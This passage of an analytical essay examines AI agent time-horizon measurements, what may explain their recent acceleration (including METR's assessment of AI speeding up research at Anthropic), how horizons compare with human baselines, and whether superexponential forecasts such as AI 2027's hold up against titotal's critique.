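Epoch AI finds that growth in its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with these changes causing the faster growth, but it can't separate their effects. Epoch AI points out elsewhere that developers expanded reinforcement learning, spent more computing on each answer and taught models to write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

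If reinforcement learning is responsible, there is a good argument that the fast growth can't last. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model's initial training and $100,000 on reinforcement learning. It can increase its reinforcement learning spending tenfold three times, to $100 million, and only double the total cost. A fourth tenfold increase brings the total to $1.1 billion. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already scaled reinforcement learning up about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

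*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the rapid scale-up would last "probably not much more than another year" and that growth would therefore slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 estimate shows no return to the old seven-month pace, but it is too imprecise to rule out a slowdown that began during the year. The argument assumes that gains depend on the quantity of reinforcement learning. Better training problems, or methods that let models learn more from each attempt, could keep horizons growing after spending levels off.

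### Longer reasoning and better scaffolds

Reasoning models use more compute each time they run. If this inference compute has driven most of the recent progress, as Ord has argued, horizon growth should also fall back towards its earlier rate, since users have to pay for the extra reasoning on each new task.

Written reasoning clearly lengthens horizons a lot. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was an hour at most on the *Think Fast* tasks, which allow no written reasoning, and probably about 40 hours on METR's longer tasks. The two sets of tasks are too different for the ratio to measure the effect of reasoning. Horizons without reasoning have also grown fast, so longer reasoning can't be the only cause of the growth.

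Giving an older agent more computing doesn't help much, because METR already lets agents run until more computing stops helping. Newer models have gained the ability to make good use of a long run.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks that recent advances, including Claude Mythos Preview's, owe a lot to code interpreters, automatic verification and harnesses (another word for scaffolds), and less to larger models. Tools are certainly necessary, since a model that can't run code could hardly do most of METR's tasks.

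Clever scaffolds explain less of the growth. METR compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, and found no clear gain in time horizon from the commercial products. If scaffolds accounted for most of the growth, products built by large teams should have done much better. The result fits a weaker form of Marcus's claim, in which training has made models much better at using ordinary tools. The comparison doesn't show whether elaborate scaffolds help more on tasks that last weeks.

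### Training on similar tasks

Many of the gains in time horizon may come from training models on more of the relevant kind of work. On this account, the time a human takes to complete a task is mostly a rough count of the separate skills it requires, such as finding a setting in a manual or noticing that a file is corrupt. A longer task requires more skills, so it is more likely to require one that the agent never learned. More training data leaves fewer of these gaps.

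The account can also produce an exponential trend in horizons if the share of demands that an agent can't meet falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, and developers increase that data exponentially. For instance, if horizons grow in direct proportion to relevant data, a tenfold increase in data each year doubles the horizon every 3.6 months, and a fourfold increase doubles it every six months.

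It explains some things that random mistakes don't, such as why GPT-5 failed some tasks near its horizon on every attempt. It also fits the lack of speed-up on WeirdML V2, whose conditions developers had not focused on.

Developers have used much of the text that people have written. In programming and mathematics, they can make more data by having models attempt new problems and keeping the attempts that a program marks as correct. This is reinforcement learning, or close to it, and it uses compute, so in these fields the limit on data becomes largely a limit on compute. For work that no program can score, someone still has to collect examples from people.

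### Is AI labour now an input?

Every input so far depends on people to write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Agents now do some of this work, so past growth in horizons could be speeding up current growth.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR reviewed internal data that included the scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or three times would not be surprising.

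METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but calls this number very uncertain too, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would have progressed at 1.2 times its earlier pace. AI would therefore have raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the earlier one, an increase of about two-thirds.

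The central measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the only change was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

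#### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have set it off, but that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

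In informal Slack polls, employees gave far higher numbers, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if agents write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

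AI's share also seems to have risen during the period. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic said the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview came from human research without significant help from AI. So the 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind it, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is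 hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

#### Was it really twice as fast?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the public estimate at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the scores, and at 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by allowing for the one-off jump in ability that usually comes with a much larger training run, such as the one that produced Claude Mythos Preview. A line that includes this jump is less steep afterwards. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic let it publish, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, and METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. But people outside METR and Anthropic then have to trust METR's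 judgement where the public data are ambiguous.

If the pace increased by a factor of 1.4 instead of two, and 80% of that increase came from AI, then AI raised the pace by about 30%, less than half as much as in METR's central estimate.

Anthropic's own statements have moved towards METR's figure. The company's threshold is the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report estimated a speedup of less than two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its threshold, based on its current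 pace and what it expects from its next models. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking fast, but crossing this threshold also commits Anthropic to expensive security measures.

#### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which may also have sped up OpenAI about a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, breaks the Epoch index down by company. The acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show nothing like it until late 2025. So each company sped up once, about twofold, at different times. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice, to four times its earlier pace. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's may not be due to them either.

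This weakens METR's argument from persistence. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, apparently without much help from AI, so a lasting speed-up can happen without AI labour. But Anthropic was already selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning much later than it adopted it. METR saw the relevant records and still gave AI most of the credit.

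Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, has a different objection. An economist, he had earlier checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and come away convinced that the acceleration was real. He disputes AI's share of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for their experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher:

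software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait for compute. When labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives 44% for AI labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

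The formula also implies that AI would have to raise researchers' output 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress with no extra compute. If compute doubled too, a twofold rise would be enough, which is easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate.

Whether this makes AI less important is partly a question of definition, because on Tadepalli's account AI is the reason for buying the extra compute. In practice, if experiments need that much compute, a shortage or a legal restriction would slow progress even at a company with excellent agents. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this view, which changed several times during the assessment.

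#### From Anthropic's pace to the frontier horizon

METR's assessment measures an index of capabilities, which must then be converted into horizons. Naam's rule of thumb is that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch index. If that still holds and Anthropic's version of the index behaves similarly, gaining points twice as fast would halve the horizon doubling time for Anthropic's models. TH1.1 can't be used to test this because the company's best models are beyond its range.

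The frontier horizon, which is set by the best agent from any company, may not have sped up as much. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals. METR considers this a possible reason why the estimate falls to 1.4 when the rivals' models are included. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is too imprecise to show whether the frontier sped up as much as Anthropic did.

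More data should help separate the explanations. If Anthropic was simply late to benefit from reinforcement learning, its progress should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI labour is the main cause, each better model should raise the rate again, unless compute for experiments runs short.

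## What does a horizon mean at and beyond human level?

A time horizon measures agents in human hours, but it is a poor test of whether an agent has reached human level. METR's baseliners have a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, which agents passed in 2025. The scale is also vaguer for tasks that take months or years, because nobody has timed people on them. An agent that did at least as well as people at every task length would have an infinite horizon relative to them, even if it often failed.

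### The human horizon

A skilled person typically needs about eight hours for an eight-hour task, so someone with eight hours to spend should finish roughly half of such tasks in time. On this reasoning, a person's horizon is the time they have available. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of around eight hours. But when they fitted the curve they use for agents to the baseliners' results, they got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 had a longer horizon, at 110 minutes.

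Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because many baseliners gave up early or lacked the right expertise. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* similarly attributes the low figure to people being unwilling to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay.

These failures lower the human horizon but don't affect the scale itself, because METR sets a task's length from successful attempts only. Suppose ten people each spend two hours on a task and four succeed. METR records a two-hour task, though an employer would have to pay for five hours of work per success. An agent that completes half of such tasks gets a two-hour horizon, even though it succeeds more often than the people did. The scale therefore favours humans, because it compares all of an agent's attempts with only the successful human ones. In its 2025 comparison of fields, METR adjusted for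 this where it had the data by counting a task as longer if fewer people completed it.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares success rates directly. It looks for the task length at which an agent's curve crosses the baseliners' curve. If the agent has horizon h and slope β, and the baseliners have h₀ and β₀, the curves cross at the length t given by

log₂ t = (β log₂ h − β₀ log₂ h₀) / (β − β₀)

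The baseliners have a horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.39, while GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58. Their curves cross at about four and a half hours, where both succeed a little over a third of the time. GPT-5 does better on shorter tasks, but the baseliners' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so they do better on longer ones.

The table shows how the crossing point would move if the baseliners had been more successful on long tasks. The hypothetical stronger group completes half of all 16-hour tasks, compared with the 22% that METR's human curve implies. GPT-5's figure in the last column comes from applying the same formula to the rounded values above.

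| Agent | Crossing with METR's baseliners | Crossing with stronger baseliners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 h 29 min | about 28 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7 h 20 min | 39 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 36 min |

The figure of 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years, comes from Claude Opus 4.5's slope being almost the same as the baseliners', so the curves barely converge. Both curves predict almost no successes at that length, and the post's author warns against reading much into the number. The same agent beats people either at every practical length or only on tasks of about half an hour, depending on how good the human comparison group is. A horizon "longer than the human horizon" is only longer than that of freelancers who could give up whenever they liked.

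### Tasks too long to time

In his January note for METR, Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks are not sampled from a sharply defined population, so two teams could add longer tasks to the suite in different but reasonable ways and get quite different trends. METR already relies mostly on estimates for tasks of eight hours or more.

Even on short tasks, the recorded time includes more than the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding.

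On tasks lasting months, people also learn on the job. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees begin to produce value after about a month, and settling in can take from a few weeks to more than a year. Someone who starts a 2,000-hour project as a newcomer will be an expert on it well before the end and get much more done in the last 500 hours than in the first 500. How long the project takes therefore depends on how fast that person learns as well as on how much work there is.

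Most projects that last months also need several people, whereas all of METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without any feedback. He says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves interacting with a person. Lee adds that goals may change during a project, so after a year the original test of success may no longer describe what anyone wants.

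Labour time and calendar time can differ. One person working for a year and 12 people working for a month both supply about 2,000 hours. If the project consists of 12 independent parts, it counts under METR's rule as a one-month task done 12 times. If every step depends on the one before, extra people don't help, and it counts as a one-year task. Most large projects are somewhere in between, so their length depends on how the manager divides the work.

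Some projects mostly involve waiting. A trial of a new crop might need 200 hours of work spread over two growing seasons. Calling it a two-year task exaggerates its difficulty for an agent, but calling it a 200-hour task hides that no agent could finish it in a week.

### One long task or many short ones?

The AI Futures Project argues that people complete long projects by treating them as a series of smaller goals. Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years building Facebook, but he worked on one stage at a time, such as programming the website, raising money or hiring staff. He needed the skills for each stage, along with memory, planning and the ability to learn new skills and choose between them, but no separate skill for twenty-year projects.

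If this is right, getting from a horizon of one second to one day takes more new abilities than getting from one year to 100,000 years, though both are roughly 100,000-fold increases. It would also explain why people don't seem to have horizons in the way that AI does. For example, a programmer who can write short programs can also write long ones.

An agent would still have to be extremely reliable to complete a project made up entirely of short tasks. Even with a 99% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake, it would complete a 250-day working year only 8% of the time.

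Agents may also be slow to acquire the planning and memory that projects require. The AI Futures Project cites a 2020 report in which Cotra argued that the data needed for training depends on how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, while it may take years to tell whether founding a company was a success. Playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours. People can learn from far fewer examples, and evolution has prepared them for long-term goals such as finding a mate.

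Long tasks may also contain harder steps. Another forum post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, points out that METR's eight-hour task of speeding up a trading program has many more steps than its three-second question about file names and is also a much harder problem.

The post illustrates the difference with chess. An intermediate player whose queen is under attack may consider only moves that save the queen, and so overlook a better move that puts the opponent's king in check. Memory and planning won't help a player who never considers the right move. By contrast, extending a video game from two levels to 100 mostly adds steps. The "444 billion minutes" post likewise suggests that very long tasks on METR's scale might be more like proving a difficult theorem than writing a large but routine program.

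Each account probably fits some projects. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could operate the programs but forgot constraints and missed messages, which suggests that they mainly struggled to keep track of the whole job. An agent with a perfect memory could still fail at a research project that depends on a new concept.

To separate the two difficulties, a person could divide a long task into stages, write the plan and handover notes, and have the agent attempt each stage separately. An agent that passes every stage but fails the undivided task lacks planning ability or memory. One that fails a stage even with good notes probably lacks the skill or insight for it.

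### The infinite horizon

Kwa and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, because it would succeed at least 50% of the time on every task that human experts can complete, however long. It might still be no better than those experts, so an infinite horizon would not make it arbitrarily capable. Horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point to become infinite by a particular date.

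The argument works only if experts would succeed often enough on very long tasks. Suppose an agent had the same success rate as METR's baseliners at every task length. Its horizon relative to people would be infinite, because its success rate would never fall to half of theirs, but its absolute 50% horizon would still be an hour and a half.

More motivated baseliners would have a longer horizon, but some tasks are too hard for almost everyone. If one expert team in five completes a certain kind of ten-year project, an equally good agent will fail four times out of five.

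The fitted curves show the same difference. In METR's formula, an agent's 50% horizon becomes infinite only if its slope falls to zero, so that long tasks are no harder for it than short ones. The "444 billion minutes" post calls this unrealistic. The agent's horizon relative to people becomes infinite if its slope just matches theirs, as long as it already does better than they do on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly met this condition, but only against METR's weak baseliners.

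*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that an absolute horizon must be finite. If an agent has any chance of making a mistake it can't recover from, its success rate approaches zero as tasks get longer. Better error correction lowers that chance, but the author knows of no way to make it exactly zero.

This limit could be too distant to matter. An agent that averaged one fatal mistake per 10,000 hours of human work would have a 50% horizon of about 6,900 hours, or three and a half working years. People's projects fail too, so such an agent could still be as reliable as people on tasks of every length.

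The pass mark also matters. Suppose an agent builds a game with 100 levels, and each level has a 95% chance of working. If every level has to work, the agent passes less than 1% of the time. If only 80% have to work, it almost always passes, and a longer game would make passing even more likely.

### What could replace the horizon?

Once an agent does at least as well as people on tasks of every testable length, time horizons can't show further progress. Researchers could instead compare the agent with human experts who have the same budget, as METR does with its expenditure horizon. This comparison doesn't require human completion times or pass marks.

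But the expenditure horizon would eventually become infinite too, if the agent made more progress per dollar than people at every budget. Researchers could then report its lead at a few fixed budgets, for example as the amount of human labour that would produce the same improvement as $10,000 spent on the agent.

Speed can distinguish between agents that all succeed. If two agents can both do a project that takes ten people a year, one that finishes in a month would speed up research far more than one that needs ten months. Agents should be compared with the fastest team a company could reasonably assemble, because a company in a hurry wouldn't give the job to one person. The measurement would have to cover whole projects, including time spent waiting for experiments, or it would exaggerate how much sooner the work gets done.

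Open problems could show whether an agent can do what no person has done. They have no human completion time, but failed attempts can provide a rough minimum. Kwa mentions survival analysis, a statistical method that would treat a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that a task takes more than X hours. If 50 mathematicians have each spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it, the problem would probably take one mathematician more than 100 hours, but it could take 200 hours or 20,000.

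One solved problem is also weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. A developer might try its agent on thousands of problems and announce only the few it solved, some of which may have been open only because nobody had worked on them seriously. A fair test would fix the list of problems in advance, record how much effort experts had already put into each, and count every failure. The share of problems solved would still be hard to compare with METR's horizons, which are lengths of time.

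## Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Time horizons could grow faster than exponentially, and they would have to at some point for an agent to reach an infinite horizon by a particular date. The data so far can't settle the question, because curves with a constant doubling time and curves with a shrinking doubling time fit about equally well. Their forecasts differ enormously after about two years, but by then the tasks needed to distinguish them would take people many months.

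### Growth on a logarithmic chart

Charts of time horizons usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every doubling covers the same distance.

| Growth | How the horizon changes | Shape on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gains the same number of hours each year | Rises less and less steeply |
| Exponential | Doubles in a constant time | Straight line |
| Superexponential | Doubles in less and less time | Bends upwards |
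| Hyperbolic | Doubles in less and less time, and becomes infinite at a fixed date | Bends upwards until it is vertical |

A superexponential curve can stay finite at every date. An example is a horizon that doubles twice in the first year, three times in the second and four times in the third. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The simplest one is

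H = C/(t* − t)

where C is a constant and t* is the date at which the horizon H becomes infinite. The horizon doubles whenever the time left until t* halves. If 20 months remain, the next doubling takes ten months, the one after that five, and the one after that two and a half.

### The AI 2027 formula

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made the best-known superexponential forecast in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*. They gave a 40 to 45% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, 45 to 50% to exponential growth, and 10% to slower growth.

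If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months. At a constant four months per doubling, only ten would fit in that time.

| Time elapsed | Growth with a constant doubling time | Growth when each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
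| 12 months | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 3.8 million-fold |
| 40 months | 1,024-fold | Infinite |

In general, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is

H = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon. The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. Another way to see this is that the doubling time at time t is T₀ − αt. With α = 0.1 it falls by 1.2 months every year until nothing is left. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025, which puts the infinite horizon 45 months later, in December 2028. The simplest hyperbola is the special case in which α is one half.

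### Why growth might speed up

The case for superexponential growth rests partly on the idea that an AI could have an infinite horizon. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written mostly by Lifland, argues that an AI far better than people at programming would probably have one. It uses the example of programmers who work 100 times as fast. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of finishing a task in the time allowed. A fast one can make 100 attempts in that time, which gives an 87% chance of finishing if the attempts are independent and success is easy to recognise. The fast programmers would therefore succeed more than 80% of the time at every task length where ordinary ones succeed at least 1.6% of the time.

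Real attempts are rarely that independent. If people fail at a task because nobody has had the necessary idea, 100 attempts may all fail for the same reason. The argument also doesn't show when growth would speed up. Horizons could grow exponentially until just before AI reached that level, though the AI Futures Project thinks the acceleration would probably show earlier.

Growth would also speed up if, as the AI Futures Project believes, longer tasks need fewer new skills. A one-year task is 11 doublings longer than a one-hour task, so if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one year to two takes less than a third of the time needed to go from one hour to two.

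Lifland checked this against his own experience of programming. He compared projects that take hours with projects that take weeks, and estimated that each doubling in that range should take about 0.93 times as long as the one before. Between weeks and years, he estimated about 0.7 times as long. He therefore expects most of the acceleration to come once horizons reach weeks or months. These estimates are one person's impressions, and there is hardly any data on agents at those lengths.

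AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research, but whether this makes growth superexponential depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each doubling needs the same amount of research and makes research 11% faster, every doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the formula above applies. If each doubling also needs 11% more research than the last, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. *Timelines Forecast* includes this feedback on top of the 10% assumption, so even its "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially over calendar time.

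### Why it might not

The inputs to AI research may grow more slowly. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that growth in computing power would halve from 2029, because companies could not keep raising their spending as fast, and that growth in the number of researchers would slow around 2028. A month after publication, Lifland revised how the model treats diminishing returns, so that each doubling of total research to date brings the same progress. The revision delayed the model's median forecast by 13 months.

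Longer tasks may bring difficulties that shorter ones don't. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argues that an amateur can often get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. Models also have far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to learn from. titotal admits to having no experience of AI research, and this argument is as untested as Lifland's.

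The record up to early 2025 also fits an exponential well. METR fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fit much better than the other two, explaining at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

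This is good evidence against linear growth but weak evidence against the *AI 2027* curve. On a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the last, a much larger reduction than the 10% in *AI 2027*. METR didn't fit milder superexponential curves because, with only 12 frontier models, an extra parameter would probably have fit noise. Its comparison also predates most of the fast growth of 2025 and 2026.

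### titotal's critique of the forecast

titotal's main objection, published in June 2025, is that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on the horizon today. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the *AI 2027* program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and it still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms an AI company's best engineers at all their coding work. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the formula takes 44 months to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, and then goes from 15 minutes to infinity in one more month.

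The AI Futures Project replies that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the initial doubling time. On its view, doublings get easier because agents have become more capable, so an agent with a much shorter horizon would have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should move to the right, so that the doubling time at 15 minutes is still 4.5 months. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't address titotal's more practical objection that small changes in α move the date a lot and the original model treated α as known exactly. If α is 0.08 instead of 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months instead of 45. Lifland added uncertainty about α in May 2025.

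titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched past horizons poorly. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

The authors traced most of this to a bug. Their program was meant to raise the *extra* speed from AI steadily, from 0.1 to 7.5 times the normal pace, but it raised the total speed instead, from 1.1 to 8.5 times. Halfway along, research ran at 3.06 times the normal pace instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast nine months later and made the superexponential curve fit the past much better. The authors concede that the good fit owed a lot to luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication.

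Past data do little to show whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. Consider a projection backward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months at that point and no help from AI. If each earlier doubling took longer, in line with the 10% rule, GPT-2's two-second horizon should have appeared in early 2017. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it should have appeared in early 2021. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, so both projections are off by two years, in opposite directions.

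The authors had widely shared a chart in which each doubling supposedly got 15% easier. titotal also found that its curve didn't come from the forecasting model. The authors agreed, and later discovered that a separate bug had made the curve too steep in 2025. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had described new models' results as consistent with the superexponential prediction. In their reply, the authors accept that those results were mostly evidence of a short doubling time rather than a shrinking one.

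Corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few from the authors themselves, moved Lifland's median for this version of the model back by more than two years. Its replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median for fully automated coding three to five years later than the original had, mainly because it better models how AI speeds up research. The authors now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%. They kept the formula but reduced α to a median of 0.08.

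That is close to the 0.084 that titotal got by fitting the formula to METR's data. But titotal also fitted a second curve, in which the number of doublings per year rises steadily. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the years with data, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data points to ignore, and they put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. The AI Futures Project said it liked this part of the critique, which has held up better than the rest.

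### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests the same idea more formally, on the TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2. Instead of estimating the horizons first and the trend afterwards, as METR does, the reanalysis estimates both at once. It uses a standard model from item response theory, in which an AI of ability θ passes a task with probability

p = σ(a(θ − b))

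Here b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of human completion time, plus a random amount for each task. That random amount is the main difference from METR's method, because it allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty.

The author then used four models of how ability changes with release date. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so if it rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals.

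| Ability over time | Horizon growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | Either side of exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
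| S-curve | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four did about equally well on a standard estimate of how accurately a model would predict results left out of the fit. The choice between the straight line and the quadratic moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by two and a half years. (The one-month dates are later than most because the post apparently counts a month as 720 hours, day and night. With its exponential doubling time of 4.3 months, a working month of 167 hours would come about nine months sooner.)

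The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR's results barely changed the author's initial estimate of that date, so they provide almost no information about when, or whether, horizons will become infinite.

One result does lean towards acceleration. The power law could have bent either way, and it bent upwards when fitted to the data. But TH1.1 covers few early models, and when the author added METR's older results, growth had a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Fitting a curve that can only bend gradually will make a one-off jump, such as the arrival of reasoning models, look like the start of a steady acceleration. A commenter from METR guessed that the best fits for the whole period since 2019 would be an exponential and a power law that bends up slightly.

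### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

The same reanalysis also claims, based on random differences between tasks of the same length, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

Suppose an agent passes a one-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time. If it passes the easier half of one-hour tasks 95% of the time and the harder half 47% of the time, its success rate on a random one-hour task is 71%. The hard tasks lower the rate more than the easy ones raise it, because success can't rise above 100%. The agent can therefore pass 80% of randomly picked tasks only if they are shorter than an hour. At a 50% success rate the two effects cancel, so variation in difficulty doesn't change the 50% horizon.

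For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes on random tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. For the best model in the data, the horizon on random tasks was about six minutes. The author found six minutes rather short, having seen models finish longer jobs in one go, but thought it believable if every detail had to be right the first time.

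The figure for random tasks is more useful to an employer. The people from METR who replied agreed, but said this was the figure METR had measured. They argued that because METR fits its curve to every run on every task, hard and easy, the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. The author withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that they describe random tasks either.

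A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. He had heard that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time. If a ten-minute task is estimated to take an hour, it looks like a surprisingly easy one-hour task. The reanalysis counts errors like this as real differences in difficulty, which widens the spread in difficulty and shortens the 80% horizon. His own model calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed.

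The tenfold correction is therefore probably much too large. Two careful models of nearly the same data differ by a factor of about 20 at 80% success, and according to the reanalysis itself, the answer depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions. The effect on forecasts is smaller. Using random tasks instead of average ones delays the forecast dates for the 80% horizon by 10 to 20 months, and by less on the superexponential curves, where later doublings take less time.

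### What would tell the curves apart?

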